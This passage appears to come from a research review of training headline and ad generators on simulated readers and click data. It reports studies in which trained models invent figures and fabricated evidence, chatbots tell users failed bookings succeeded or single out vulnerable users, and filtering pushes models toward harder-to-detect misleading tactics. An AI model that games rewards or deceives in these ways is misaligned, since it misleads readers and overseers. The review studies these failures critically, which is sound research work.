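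In 51 of 188 tests, Gemini's generic reader gave every headline the same average score. A generator rewarded with those scores would learn nothing from them. The panel produced such ties in only three tests, but its extra distinctions were mostly wrong, so variation in the scores is a poor sign of a useful reward.

### Overreaction to rewritten headlines

A simulator can also exaggerate how much a change of wording matters. Feroz and Kunst (2026) tested this in *Can AI Debias the News?* with ten opinion headlines and their teasers from MSNBC, a liberal U.S. news outlet. They had OpenAI's o3-mini replace emotional words with milder ones, such as "attack" with "criticism". Then 176 Republicans each saw a random mix of originals and rewrites and rated the headlines on seven-point scales.

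The rewrites raised the human readers' trust by 0.05 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When the researchers had o3-mini simulate 176 readers with matching profiles, trust rose by 0.27 points. Five other OpenAI models also predicted improvements on every measure, although the human readers showed none. o3-mini had written the rewrites, but a bias toward its own work would not explain why the other models overestimated the effect.

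In a second experiment, o3-mini rephrased whole headlines in a style meant to suit conservatives. This time, conservative readers responded, but less than the simulation predicted. Their trust rose by 0.37 points, compared with 0.54 in the simulation, and their sense that the headline told the whole story rose by 0.15 points, compared with 0.50. Three of the six models also predicted that the rewrites would backfire among liberals, which did not happen.

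A separate group of 100 conservatives who saw both versions side by side rated the milder rewrites slightly less biased than the originals (59.4 versus 63.1 on a 100-point scale). In the main experiment, where each reader saw only one version of a headline, the difference disappeared. Website visitors in an A/B test also see only one version, whereas many simulators compare two. A side-by-side simulator might therefore favor headlines because of differences that ordinary readers would never notice.

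Feroz and Kunst show that a simulated audience's ratings can improve even when real readers barely react. They measured trust and openness rather than clicks, so their results do not show which headlines would attract more readers.

### What a generator might learn from these errors

The table below lists the main biases. The first six rows give correlations on Jung and An's test pairs, and the last row gives changes in trust from Feroz and Kunst's first experiment. None of these simulators reads the full article, so they can't check whether a headline is accurate. The last column is inference and assumes that a generator is trained hard against the simulator, which none of these studies did.

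| Cue | Simulator's lean | Real effect | Expected drift of a generator (inference) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question mark | Asked 8B +0.075; Opus −0.072; click-trained 8B −0.176 | −0.174 | More questions with the asked 8B model; too little pressure against them with Opus; fewer questions with the click-trained model |
| Length | Asked 8B +0.151; Opus +0.171; click-trained 8B +0.160 | +0.118 at Upworthy; very slightly negative across 293 news domains | Headlines that keep growing after extra length has stopped helping |
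| Digits | Asked 8B +0.070; Opus +0.121; click-trained 8B +0.124 | +0.111 | More numbers, including invented ones if nothing checks them against the article |
| First-person words | Asked 8B +0.048; Opus +0.064; click-trained 8B +0.117 | +0.109 | More headlines with "I" or "my", even for articles without a personal story |
| Negation | Asked 8B −0.054 when asked as a reader; Opus +0.002; click-trained 8B +0.057 | No clear effect | Fewer negative statements with the asked 8B model, with little change in clicks |
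| Emphasis | Asked 8B +0.046; Opus −0.024; click-trained 8B −0.047 | No clear effect | More emphasis with the asked 8B model, with little or no gain in clicks |
| Milder emotional words | Simulated trust rises by 0.27 points | No clear effect on trust | If the reward is trust, endless word swaps that leave readers unmoved |

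## Training on click results: how surface cues take over

When a Yale team trained a headline generator on real click results, standard fine-tuning raised the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. It also made the language more hyperbolic and narrowed the vocabulary. The team's paper, *Why it Works* (Wang, Sudhir and Zhou, 2026), proposed guiding such training with explanations of why headlines succeed. A retitled version, *From What Works to Why It Works*, gives these results, which are for 23,437 headlines from Upworthy's A/B tests.

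Sudhir described the same pattern in February 2026. Plain DPO made clickbait phrases 10 to 25 times as common. The generator overused its five most frequent words and almost stopped using words outside the top 500. An editor who approves headlines one at a time could miss this, because a single headline with "shocking" in it may be reasonable.

### Why real clicks did not prevent it

Upworthy's readers decided the winners by clicking, so a simulator's errors cannot explain the result.

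Exploitation is still possible with real click records. An A/B test measures how a headline performs among the headlines readers were seeing at the time. A word that attracts attention while it is rare may lose that effect once it appears in nearly half of all headlines, and no test in the log covers that case.

DPO training also builds a kind of reward model into the generator. The reward for a headline *y* is β × *m*(*y*), where *m*(*y*) is the log of the ratio of the headline's probability after training to its probability before. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a length-corrected version of this reward. Because the reward is learned from old headlines, it can misjudge new ones, just as a click-trained simulator can.

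Without a live click test, there is no way to tell whether the "shocking" headlines lost clicks or won clicks and disappointed readers.

### How a modest advantage becomes a dominant habit

The term σ(β × (*m*(*w*) − *m*(*l*))) in the DPO loss is the implied chance that headline *w* beats headline *l*. When β is small, even a slight preference requires a large change in the generator's probabilities for the two headlines.

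Suppose that headlines with "shocking" win 61.5% of comparisons with otherwise similar headlines, and that β is 0.1, the value *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used for DPO. A 61.5% chance of winning requires β times the gap in *m* to equal log(0.615/0.385), or about 0.47. The gap must then be 4.7, so training multiplies the odds of the word by e^4.7, or about 110. This raises its share from 0.7% to 43.7%.

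In general, if headlines with a cue win a share *p* of such comparisons, the ideal result of training is

new odds = old odds × (*p*/(1 − *p*))^(1/β)

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives an equivalent formula for both DPO and reinforcement learning with a drift penalty. The table applies the formula to a word that initially appears in 0.7% of headlines.

| Comparisons the word wins | Final share, β = 0.1 | Final share, β = 0.5 |
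|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 55% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 60% | 28.9% | 1.6% |
| 65% | 77.5% | 2.4% |
| 70% | 97.1% | 3.7% |

These figures only illustrate the mechanism. The word's advantage in the Yale experiment's data may be larger or smaller, and real training can stop short of the ideal or overshoot it.

Imitating winners would have a much weaker effect. If "shocking" appears in 1% of logged headlines and wins 61.5% of its comparisons, it appears in about 1.2% of winners and 0.8% of losers. A generator that imitated the winners would use the word in about 1.2% of its headlines.

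The same formula can explain why rare words disappear. With β at 0.1, a word that starts at 0.7% and wins 45% of its comparisons falls to about 0.1%. Question headlines won about a third of their comparisons in Jung and An's test pairs, so a generator that started with 30% questions would end with 0.04%.

Training need not narrow the output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that the ideal result may or may not be more concentrated than human writing, depending on the reward, the starting model and the human texts used for comparison. For example, if the starting model already overuses a phrase that readers dislike, training on clicks could make its headlines more varied.

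### Cues that identify the source

Some cues predict the preferred text only because the preferred and rejected texts come from different writers. Curci and colleagues studied a shortcut for building training pairs, in which a larger model always supplies the preferred answer and a smaller model always supplies the rejected one. If a cue appears in a share *a* of preferred texts and a share *b* of rejected texts, guessing the preferred text from that cue alone succeeds with probability

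½ + ½ × |*a* − *b*|

When all the pairs come from the same two models, a stylistic habit that only one of them has can reveal the label, and collecting more pairs from them will not help. Across four benchmarks, training on such pairs lowered a small model's average score by 0.14 points, while training on pairs from many models, ranked by a judge model, raised it by 4.8 points.

Upworthy's staff wrote both headlines in each comparison, so this problem should matter less for the Yale data. But the formula also shows why a cue like "shocking" is hard to find in advance. If it appears in 1.2% of winners and 0.8% of losers, it predicts the winner only 50.2% of the time across all pairs. A routine check for cues that predict the label would probably miss it, although DPO could still make it dominant.

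A separate reward model can further amplify surface cues. Zhang and colleagues removed every example with bold text from a set of preference pairs and trained a reward model on the rest. When two answers differed only in formatting, the model still scored the bold version higher 57.5% of the time. After the team added pairs in which the bold answer always won, amounting to just 0.7% of the data, that figure rose to 88%.

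Next, they used several reward models to pick the best and worst of five answers for DPO training. Every trained generator used more bold text and lists than the starting model, even when its reward model was trained without the added pairs. The added pairs were perfectly consistent, whereas in headline tests a cue wins some comparisons and loses others, so a publisher cannot use the experiment to estimate how many tests it would take to bias a click-trained simulator.

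### Training on reasons as well as results

The Yale remedy gives the generator reasons why headlines win, along with the results of the tests:

1. A reasoning model reads small batches of winning and losing headlines and proposes why the winners did better. Its hypotheses include curiosity gaps, building the headline around a protagonist, and details that matter to the audience.
2. Because some of these hypotheses will be wrong, the procedure measures how each one affects the quality of generated headlines across the whole training set.
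3. A search over combinations selects the best set of hypotheses.
4. Fine-tuning then trains the generator with this set as part of its input.

According to the team, β limits how far the generator moves from its starting point, and the hypotheses limit the direction. The DPO formula suggests that the hypotheses can help only so much, because they do not change what readers clicked. Any advantage for "shocking" stays in the data and still multiplies the word's odds. However, if the frozen starting model also reads the hypotheses, they can change the word's starting rate. In the example with β at 0.1, lowering that rate from 0.7% to 0.1% would reduce the final share from 44% to 10%.

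The hypotheses may also help the generator fit the data before it comes to rely on single words. That would be consistent with the gains being largest when training data was scarce. Sudhir reports much higher engagement performance with only 25% of the A/B tests.

*From What Works to Why It Works* reports that the remedy reduced clickbait, hyperbole and vocabulary collapse without explicitly targeting any of them. The team also tried human expertise, a language model's general knowledge, four other hypothesis generators and a direct penalty on clickbait. None improved every measure, though some may have improved several.

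Human evaluators preferred the remedy's headlines 38% of the time, compared with 31.5% for standard fine-tuning. If these are shares of the same votes, the remedy won about 55% of the votes cast for either method. These figures come from the retitled version of the paper, and earlier reports on the project gave a wider gap, 44% against about 30%.

The Yale evaluators may have had good reason to dislike the repetitive wording, but their votes do not show which headlines would have won a live test. The students in Ye and colleagues' survey did no better than chance at picking the headlines that won clicks.

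Sudhir also compares the models by "catchiness" scores, on which the language model before alignment reached only 12% to 25%. Standard DPO does not need such a score, but the remedy must measure the quality of newly generated headlines to test its hypotheses. If a model does the measuring, the search can favor hypotheses that exploit the model's errors, which brings back part of the problem that real click data was supposed to avoid.

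Even a hypothesis that past tests support may fail in another domain. *Words That Work* derived hypotheses from more than 32,000 headline A/B tests and checked some of them on 1,600 other tests and more than 5,000 social media posts. Describing physical reactions raised engagement, and focusing on positive human behavior lowered it. Mentioning multimedia, such as GIFs or videos, raised engagement in one domain and lowered it in another.

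### Earlier headline writers with learned rewards

Researchers had run into reward exploitation years earlier, with much smaller models. In *Clickbait?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained a model to write sensational Chinese headlines. The reward came from a scorer trained on comment counts instead of clicks. Its sensational examples were Tencent News headlines that had attracted many comments, and its dull examples were headlines from a summarization model. The scorer was right on 65% of 100 human-labeled headlines.

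Maximizing this reward produced nonsense. One headline about design principles for wearable devices got 0.99996 out of 1 from the scorer, even though it ended, in translation, with "this message message pity introduction".

The training data may explain part of this failure. People wrote all the sensational examples and a machine wrote all the dull ones, so the scorer could succeed by recognizing the source, as in Curci and colleagues' model pairs. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

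Their solution was to mix reinforcement learning with imitation of human headlines. If *s* is the scorer's rating of the human headline for an article, the training loss is

(1 − *s*) × reinforcement loss + *s* × imitation loss

The generator mostly learns to copy a human headline rated 0.9, but for one rated 0.2, reinforcement learning gets four times the weight of imitation. Most human headlines in the dataset had low ratings, so reinforcement learning received 76% of the weight on average, and some unnatural phrases remained. The team removed these phrases by training only on articles whose human headline rated above 0.1.

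Ten annotators then judged headlines for 50 articles. They called 60.8% of this generator's headlines sensational, compared with 51.8% for a generator trained with a fixed half-and-half mix and 57.8% for the human originals. They rated 79.4% of the generator's headlines as fluent, about the same as with imitation alone. As intended, imitation kept the language natural while allowing more drama. For example, a headline about rising house prices in Baoding gained the words "this is crazy". The annotators judged sensationalism and fluency, so their ratings do not show whether the headlines were accurate or would have attracted clicks.

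Song, Shuai and colleagues (2020), in *Attractive or Faithful?*, tried to make English headlines popular without making them misleading. They also learned from comment counts, because only platforms have click rates. Their predictor was 65% accurate at identifying whether a headline had drawn more comments than the median. The reward added this prediction to a measure of how many words the new headline shared with the original.

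In a survey of 73 people, respondents said they would click this generator's headline in 63% of comparisons with a similar system trained without the popularity reward. The two systems scored about equally on relevance, but word overlap is a weak check on meaning. For example, one generated headline, "'Planet earth' is getting a sequel, says sweeping documentary", attributes the news of the sequel to the documentary itself.

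The predictor is also probably responding to something besides popularity. It classified 44% of the trained generator's headlines as attractive, but only 25% of those that journalists had written. Even three generators trained without the popularity reward scored higher than the journalists, at between 33% and 38%.

### Steering a rewriter away from clickbait

If rewarding engagement leads to clickbait, an obvious response is to reward engagement and penalize clickbait at the same time. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* does this while the headline is being written, without retraining the language model. One guide model estimates whether the words so far belong to a clickbait headline. A second guide detects engagement tactics, such as curiosity gaps and emotional framing. For each possible next word, the system computes

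log(probability of the word) + λ₊ × engagement − λ₋ × clickbait

Here λ₊ and λ₋ set the strength of the two guides. Higher scores make a word more likely to appear.

The guides learned from neutral Reuters headlines and clickbait versions that GPT-4o-mini had written. On unseen examples of the same kind, the clickbait guide had an AUROC above 0.99, meaning it scored a random clickbait headline above a random neutral one more than 99% of the time. This is easier than recognizing clickbait in general, because the guide could have learned to tell Reuters headlines from GPT-4o-mini's.

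The published examples suggest that the guides still allow very dramatic headlines. With the clickbait penalty on, the neutral headline "Venezuelan crisis spawns boom in gambling" became "Venezuela's Desperate Struggle Highlights Troubled Citizens' Frenzied Quest for Luck". Without the penalty, a headline about Apple and encryption policy mentioned a "deepening divide". The version with the penalty added "Behind Closed Doors" and "Encryption Secrets", which arguably made it more like clickbait. These are individual examples, and the study includes no human ratings or click tests.

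The formula helps explain why the penalty may be too weak. The clickbait score lies between 0 and 1, and the examples used a λ₋ of 1. Even if one word would raise the score from 0 to 1 and another would leave it at 0, the penalty reduces the first word's probability relative to the second's by a factor of only e, or about 2.7. Once the opening of a headline has a high clickbait score, most continuations receive nearly the same penalty, so the guide has little further influence on the choice.

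A larger λ₋ would strengthen the penalty but also increase the influence of the guide's mistakes. The system only adjusts word choices during writing, so the generator does not learn from one headline to the next which wording gets past the guides. Building the guides into reinforcement learning, which the team suggests for future work, would allow it to learn this. The generator could then settle on exaggerations that raise the engagement score but don't resemble the clickbait GPT-4o-mini wrote.

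## Training on simulated audiences: engagement gains and false claims

A generator can also learn without click records, using only the choices of simulated readers. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, October 2025) reports the closest published experiment to the full loop. El and Zou trained two language models to write sales pitches, campaign speeches and social-media posts about news articles, with simulated readers supplying the training signal. After training, both models' posts won more simulated likes. In the main experiment, one model made more false claims in its posts than before, and the other made fewer.

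### How the writers learned

The writer models were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, two open models with 8 billion parameters. For the social-media task, each model received a CNN or Daily Mail article and wrote posts about it. The instructions were to get as many likes as possible "while staying faithful to the facts". OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini then played 20 personas, who compared drafts and chose the one they would like. Each persona had a short biography, and the two published examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and the bitter actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

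El and Zou used the choices to train the writer in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the writer learned to reproduce the winning drafts. In a variant called text feedback, it also learned to predict what the personas thought of the drafts, so that it could learn from their reasons as well as their choices.

The published audience prompt contains the persona's biography and two posts, but not the article. A simulated reader therefore had no direct way to tell an invented casualty figure from a real one.

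### Two models, opposite results

To measure engagement, El and Zou had the audience choose between posts from a model before and after training. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement. To measure disinformation, they had gpt-4o check whether a post contained a number or other quantitative claim missing from the writer's prompt. They repeated the experiment with a second audience, which had random demographic profiles (age, sex, education, income, and urban or rural home) instead of biographies.

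| Audience | Writer | Training | Win rate after training | Posts with added numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Qwen | Winners only | 55.4% | 1.66% → 3.97% |
| Biographies | Qwen | Text feedback | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Biographies | Llama | Winners only | 52.8% | 7.78% → 6.64% |
| Biographies | Llama | Text feedback | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
| Demographics | Qwen | Winners only | 52.4% | 2.70% → 2.38% |
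| Demographics | Qwen | Text feedback | 55.7% | 2.70% → 4.79% |
| Demographics | Llama | Winners only | 55.1% | 5.86% → 4.39% |
| Demographics | Llama | Text feedback | 55.8% | 5.86% → 5.66% |

Engagement rose in all eight cases. Added numbers became more common in only three, all of them with Qwen.

In their abstract, El and Zou highlight the second row as a 7.5% engagement boost with 188.6% more disinformation. That is a rise from about 17 to 48 offending posts per thousand. Even after training, Qwen added numbers less often than Llama had before any training, so a publisher's choice of model could matter more than the training.

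The starting rates are also unstable. The writer's prompt does not mention the audience, so an untrained model should behave the same way in both experiments. Yet untrained Qwen added numbers to 1.66% of posts in one and 2.70% in the other. Text feedback raised the rate to 4.79% both times, a 189% increase from the lower starting rate and a 77% increase from the higher one. Llama also ended at similar rates with text feedback, 5.53% and 5.66%, but its rate fell by 2.25 points with one audience and 0.20 with the other. Part of Llama's apparent improvement may therefore be chance variation in the starting rate.

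The results support El and Zou's claim that training for an audience *can* increase false claims, since Qwen made more of them after training with text feedback for each audience. They do not support the stronger statement in the paper's discussion that such training consistently erodes alignment. Llama won more likes without adding more numbers, so engagement can grow without this kind of disinformation.

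### What counted as disinformation

The gpt-4o check looks only for new numbers, so it would miss an invented quotation or a false accusation. It would also flag a correct number that the writer knew from elsewhere. El and Zou's main example is a post about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan. The article reported at least 78 deaths. Untrained Qwen gave no figure, the version trained on winners correctly gave 78, and the version trained with text feedback gave 80.

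To validate the check, El and Zou labeled 20 social-media posts by hand, 10 positive and 10 negative. The check was right on nine of each. Ten posts are too few to establish an error rate, since one mistake in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%. The largest increase in the table is 3.1 points. El and Zou applied the same check before and after training, so a constant error rate could not produce an increase by itself. But a change in writing style could make the check err more or less often.

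A separate check for encouragement of dangerous or illegal behavior missed four of ten positive examples. The 16.3% rise in such encouragement reported in the abstract is an increase from 1.60% to 1.86% of Qwen's posts. That difference of 0.26 points is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.31 points among the three untrained runs.

### Sales pitches and campaign speeches

In the sales task, Llama's win rate rose to about 56% with either training method. With text feedback, the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, again within the variation among untrained runs. Qwen's win rate rose by only 0.1 and 0.5 points with the two methods, but the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43% after training on winners only and to 1.27% with text feedback. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the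 product description didn't mention silicone.

Vote shares in the election task rose by 2.4 to 4.9 points. The share of speeches with added numbers rose for both models, for example from 5.7% to 7.0% for Qwen trained on winners, and the share with populist language rose from 26.7% to 30.0%. With the demographic audience, populist language rose again, but the average change in added numbers was zero.

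The main figures El and Zou report for sales and elections combine results from different training runs. Their abstract pairs a 6.3% sales gain with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Llama gained 6.3 points when trained on winners only, but its misrepresentations rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise comes from training with text feedback, which increased sales by 5.9 points. For elections, the 4.9-point gain is Llama's, but the increases of 22.3% in disinformation and 12.5% in populism are from a Qwen run that gained 2.4 points. The social-media figures all come from one run.

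### Human judges of the sales pitches

El and Zou tested whether real people shared the simulated audience's preference for the trained model's sales text. They recruited 40 participants online and kept the 38 who passed attention checks. Each participant saw about 25 pairs of product descriptions, one written before training and one after, and chose the one that would make them more likely to buy. Participants preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), compared with 55.9% for the simulated audience.

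This is good evidence that some of the gain was real, but it is weaker than the reported *p*-value of 0.00016 suggests. El and Zou treated all 925 choices as independent, although there were only 49 products, with about 19 choices for each, and people are likely to agree when one description is obviously better. If choices about the same product have a correlation of 0.2, the *p*-value rises to about 0.08.

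The test also cannot show whether people reward false claims, because at a misrepresentation rate of 2.6%, only one or two of the 49 trained pitches would contain one. El and Zou report no human check of the social-media posts, where disinformation increased most, and they did not measure real purchases or clicks.

### Other experiments with simulated feedback

The risk was known before *Moloch's Bargain*. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained chatbots on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, the chatbot often claimed the booking had succeeded or discouraged the user from traveling.

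In another task, the chatbot gave therapy-style advice, and only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. Training still taught it to recognize those users from their described traits and encourage them, while treating everyone else normally. A headline generator usually has no information about individual readers, but it could learn which topics attract people who reward exaggeration. Williams and colleagues used only simulated users and built in the rewards for bad behavior, so the experiment shows the effect of training on such feedback, not how common such feedback is.

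Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) found in a follow-up, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, that the danger depends on both the model and the task. They trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on adapted versions of three of these tasks. Larger models learned less harmful behavior in the therapy task (rank correlation between size and harm of −0.84) but more in the tasks on risky decisions and political questions (+0.81 and +0.72). These results make it less surprising that Qwen and Llama moved in opposite directions.

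How training examples are selected may matter too. Williams and colleagues collected 160 conversations per round and trained on the ten highest-rated and ten lowest-rated, so even a rare harmful reply could enter the training data. Eshuijs and colleagues compared several replies to the same prompt, which mostly reinforces behavior a model already shows regularly. El and Zou also chose among drafts for the same article, so stronger selection from a larger pool might have spread invented claims faster.

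A writer can also learn the quirks of one simulator. *LOGIGEN* (2026) describes agents that earned rising rewards from their simulated training user while becoming less competent at the task. The team detected this partly by testing the agents with a different model as the user. El and Zou ran both audiences on gpt-4o-mini, so replacing the biographies with demographic profiles was not an equivalent check.

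### Why training might produce false claims

One explanation is that simulated readers are easier to fool than real ones. They do not see the article, and they may be too agreeable. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users in conversations were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, while human users were less sycophantic than the models. El and Zou suggest that real users might draw on outside knowledge and penalize fabrications. If so, the false claims result from errors in the simulator, and a better simulator or real click data would reduce them.

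The other explanation is that real readers would reward the same claims. People decide whether to click a headline before they read the article, so they can't check it either. Few readers would know whether a bombing had killed 78 people or 80. If this explanation is right, training a writer on real click data would also lead it to invent details, and only a separate check against the article would prevent that.

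In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to play prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Each prosecutor had a list of evidence and instructions to present it honestly, but the simulated judge could not see the list to check the prosecutor's claims. The reward was mainly the increase in the judge's stated probability of guilt. After 100 training steps with a skeptical judge, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. In a murder case that followed rumors of a ghost, one prosecutor invented the claim that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night.

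After Wei and colleagues adjusted for differences between cases, fabrication was still among the tactics most strongly associated with larger shifts in the judge's belief. Logical arguments were also associated with larger shifts. The prosecutor was rewarded the same way for either tactic, so training could favor whichever it found first. These results support the idea that simulated audiences reward fabrication, but the same model played the judge and identified the fabrications, and the experiment had no human judges for comparison.

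Evidence from real people comes from research on political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 UK adults talked with language models. In some conversations, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect, according to a reward model trained on how earlier participants had changed their opinions. For open models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 percentage points and added about 1.2 checkable claims per conversation. Across the experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

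Accuracy can fall even when a reward comes from real people's reactions, but this does not mean that people prefer false claims. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, suggests that a model pushed to give more information may run out of reliable facts and start using less reliable ones. The audience would then be rewarding detail, with errors as a side effect.

Some of El and Zou's results fit this third explanation. If each article has two drafts and 1.66% of drafts contain an added number, at most 3.3% of winners can contain one, even if such drafts always win. Yet Qwen's rate reached 3.97% after training only on winners. A general shift toward more specific posts could explain the excess, and the Quetta posts show such a shift, going from no figure to a correct one to a wrong one. The calculation is only suggestive, because the other starting rate, 2.70%,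 would put the limit at 5.3%, above Qwen's rate. Qwen's sales pitches also support this explanation, since they became less accurate without selling noticeably better.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) also gives direct evidence that a persuader can argue for falsehoods without losing much influence. Models argued with real participants for or against conspiracy theories, and arguing for the truth gave no consistent advantage. Participants who heard the case for a conspiracy rated the model as more informative, and trusted AI more afterward, than those who heard the case against. Later corrections reversed the effect on belief. But a later correction would not change the reward of a headline writer rewarded only for clicks, because the click is counted before the reader learns that the claim was false.

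### An experiment to separate the explanations

False claims arise too rarely on their own to settle the question, so researchers would need to create them deliberately for a test. They could write three versions of each headline: one with no number, one with a number from the article, and one with a false number of similar size. Simulated readers would judge the versions with and without the article. Each volunteer would see one version of a headline among other headlines, choose what to click, and learn afterward which numbers were false.

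Researchers could test for the side effect by removing every draft with an added number before the simulated audience votes, then training the headline generator on the winning drafts.

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Simulated readers are easier to fool | Without the article, simulated readers prefer a false number to no number, but real readers do not |
| Real readers reward false claims too | Real readers also prefer a false number to no number |
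| Errors are a side effect of more detail | The writer invents more numbers after training even though no winning draft contained one |

More than one of these results could occur. For instance, if real readers like specific numbers whether or not they are true, training could increase invented details both by rewarding them directly and by favoring detailed headlines. Comparing the true and false versions would show how much of the appeal depends on accuracy.

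### Penalties and filters

A developer could try to remove false claims without knowing which explanation is right. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 points of reward for each type of misleading or coercive tactic that a checking model found. With this penalty and a prompt that listed acceptable and unacceptable tactics, the number of misleading or coercive tactics per trial fell by more than half. But the penalty reduced coercion more than distortion, the category that includes fabrication. It also made training less effective. The shift in the judge's belief grew by about 26%, whereas under plain training with a simpler prompt it grew by 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one.

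After being trained to recognize fabrications, the prosecutors identified them almost perfectly when asked, but still used nearly as many misaligned tactics as before. For a headline system, this suggests that a generator's ability to spot false claims is a poor safeguard unless the reward also depends on accuracy.

Filtering the training data can lead a model to learn harmful behavior that is harder to detect. When Williams and colleagues used another model to discard harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, it learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter often did not flag as harmful. Similarly, if a headline filter checks only for added numbers, the generator could learn to mislead with selective quotations or unsupported hints.

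## What deployed advertising systems show

Several companies have trained or steered text generators with a signal learned from logged clicks, email opens or purchases, then tested the results on real users. These tests are the best evidence that optimizing text for a model's scores can also improve how people respond to it. None of the systems relied on prompting a language model to predict clicks, so the evidence applies to simulators trained on behavioral data, not to personas or prompted predictions.

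### Ad text on Facebook

Meta's AdLlama suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. The advertiser chooses up to five texts to run, and Facebook's delivery system shows the best-performing ones more often.

Jiang and colleagues built the reward from data collected through an older feature that let advertisers test several human-written texts for one ad. This data supplied about 7 million pairs of ads that differed only in the body text.

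The reward model picked the text with the higher CTR in only about 57% of unseen pairs. Jung and An's best simulator reached 86.5%, but they tested it only on clearly separated pairs, whereas many of the Facebook labels are close to random. If two texts have true click rates of 3.0% and 3.3% and get 2,000 showings each, the minimum for inclusion, the better one will show the lower CTR more than a quarter of the time. A weak scorer can still be useful, because a small preference for better wording adds up over many training steps, but training will also amplify any small preference it has for a surface cue.

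Jiang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a model with 7 billion parameters that already imitated curated ads. The reward rose reliably, but after a certain number of steps the text became irrelevant or repetitive, which they attribute to over-optimization. To deal with this, they used a second reward model, trained on different data, and a small set of human judgments to choose which saved version of the model to use. A second reward model can expose quirks that the first learned from its own sample, but not a bias shared by all of Meta's click data.

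The live test ran from 16 February to 25 April 2024. Meta randomly gave 34,849 U.S. advertisers either AdLlama or the imitation model, and they created about 640,000 ad variations. CTR was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at roughly 3.3% compared with 3.1% (*p* = 0.0296). The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13%. Without adjustment for advertisers' past CTR and other traits, the difference was 13%.

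The randomized test makes it likely that something the reward model learned from old ads also attracted clicks to new ones. It does not show that AdLlama writes better than people, because the comparison was with another model. It also does not separate the effect of better text from the effect of more text. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more variations, which gave the delivery system more to choose from and could have raised CTR even if the average text was no better. Advertisers also had to approve every suggestion, so they could reject the worst results of over-optimization before any user saw them. A publisher that posts generated headlines automatically would not have that check.

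### Item titles on a shopping platform

*CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* describes a system that writes item titles for Alibaba's Taobao and Tmall. An early version used ordinary sampled drafts and plain DPO on 50,000 pairs, and its titles beat the human-written ones for only 42.1% of items. The team blamed noisy click data. A model trained on items with at most 100 page views ranked unseen pairs correctly 52.3% of the time, compared with 57.6% for one trained on items with more than 500.

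The deployed method improves the drafts first. For each item, it retrieves five successful titles for related products and imitates the style of each. The team wrote 1 million titles for 200,000 items this way and tested them for two weeks alongside the human titles. Each generated title that beat the human title became the preferred text in a training pair, with the human title as the rejected text. The pair's weight in the DPO loss is

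2.5 × (its CTR lead ÷ the largest lead for that item) × confidence

Confidence is 1 if the generated title also won in a parallel group of users who saw the same content, and 0.5 otherwise. For example, suppose the human title has a CTR of 2.0% and two generated titles reach 2.6% and 2.2%. If only the 2.6% title wins again in the parallel group, its pair gets a weight of 2.5, six times the 0.42 given to the other pair.

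This filter is rough because when two titles are equally attractive, a chance win repeats half the time, so such wins still get an average confidence of 0.75. The largest lead for an item, however small, also gets the full 2.5 before the confidence discount. A model wrote every winner, and a merchant or the platform usually wrote the loser, so the generator could learn cues that merely identify a title's source, the problem Curci and colleagues studied.

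The method nevertheless worked on real shoppers. Before click-based training, the generated titles had a 0.46% lower CTR than the human titles. After training, their CTR was 1.11% higher on full traffic, and revenue per thousand showings was 1.02% higher. If advertisers pay by the click, the extra clicks would raise revenue even if shoppers bought nothing more.

The gain had been 4.76% in a two-week test on 5% of traffic, more than four times the gain after deployment. Plain DPO, which lacks the weights, gained 3.48% in the same test, so most of the improvement did not depend on them. The paper does not explain why the gain was smaller after deployment. The mix of items may have differed, or shoppers may have become used to the new style.

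Training led the generator to put attention-grabbing features first, often in brackets, as in "[IPX7 Waterproof]". The prompt forbids invented prices, promotions and endorsements, but the reward does not check for them. One title for a knee massager begins "Finally Found an Efficient Heated Knee Wrap!", which sounds like a customer's endorsement.

### What happens without the safeguards

The deployed system closest to news headlines is GESE, which writes alternative headlines for items in a Baidu content feed with more than 100 million daily users. Chen, Cheng and colleagues trained its reward model on 8 million pairs from click logs (*Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit*, 2026). The generator writes a set of headlines in one pass, and its reward combines predicted click-through rate with length, faithfulness to the content, difference from the original headline, and variety within the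 set.

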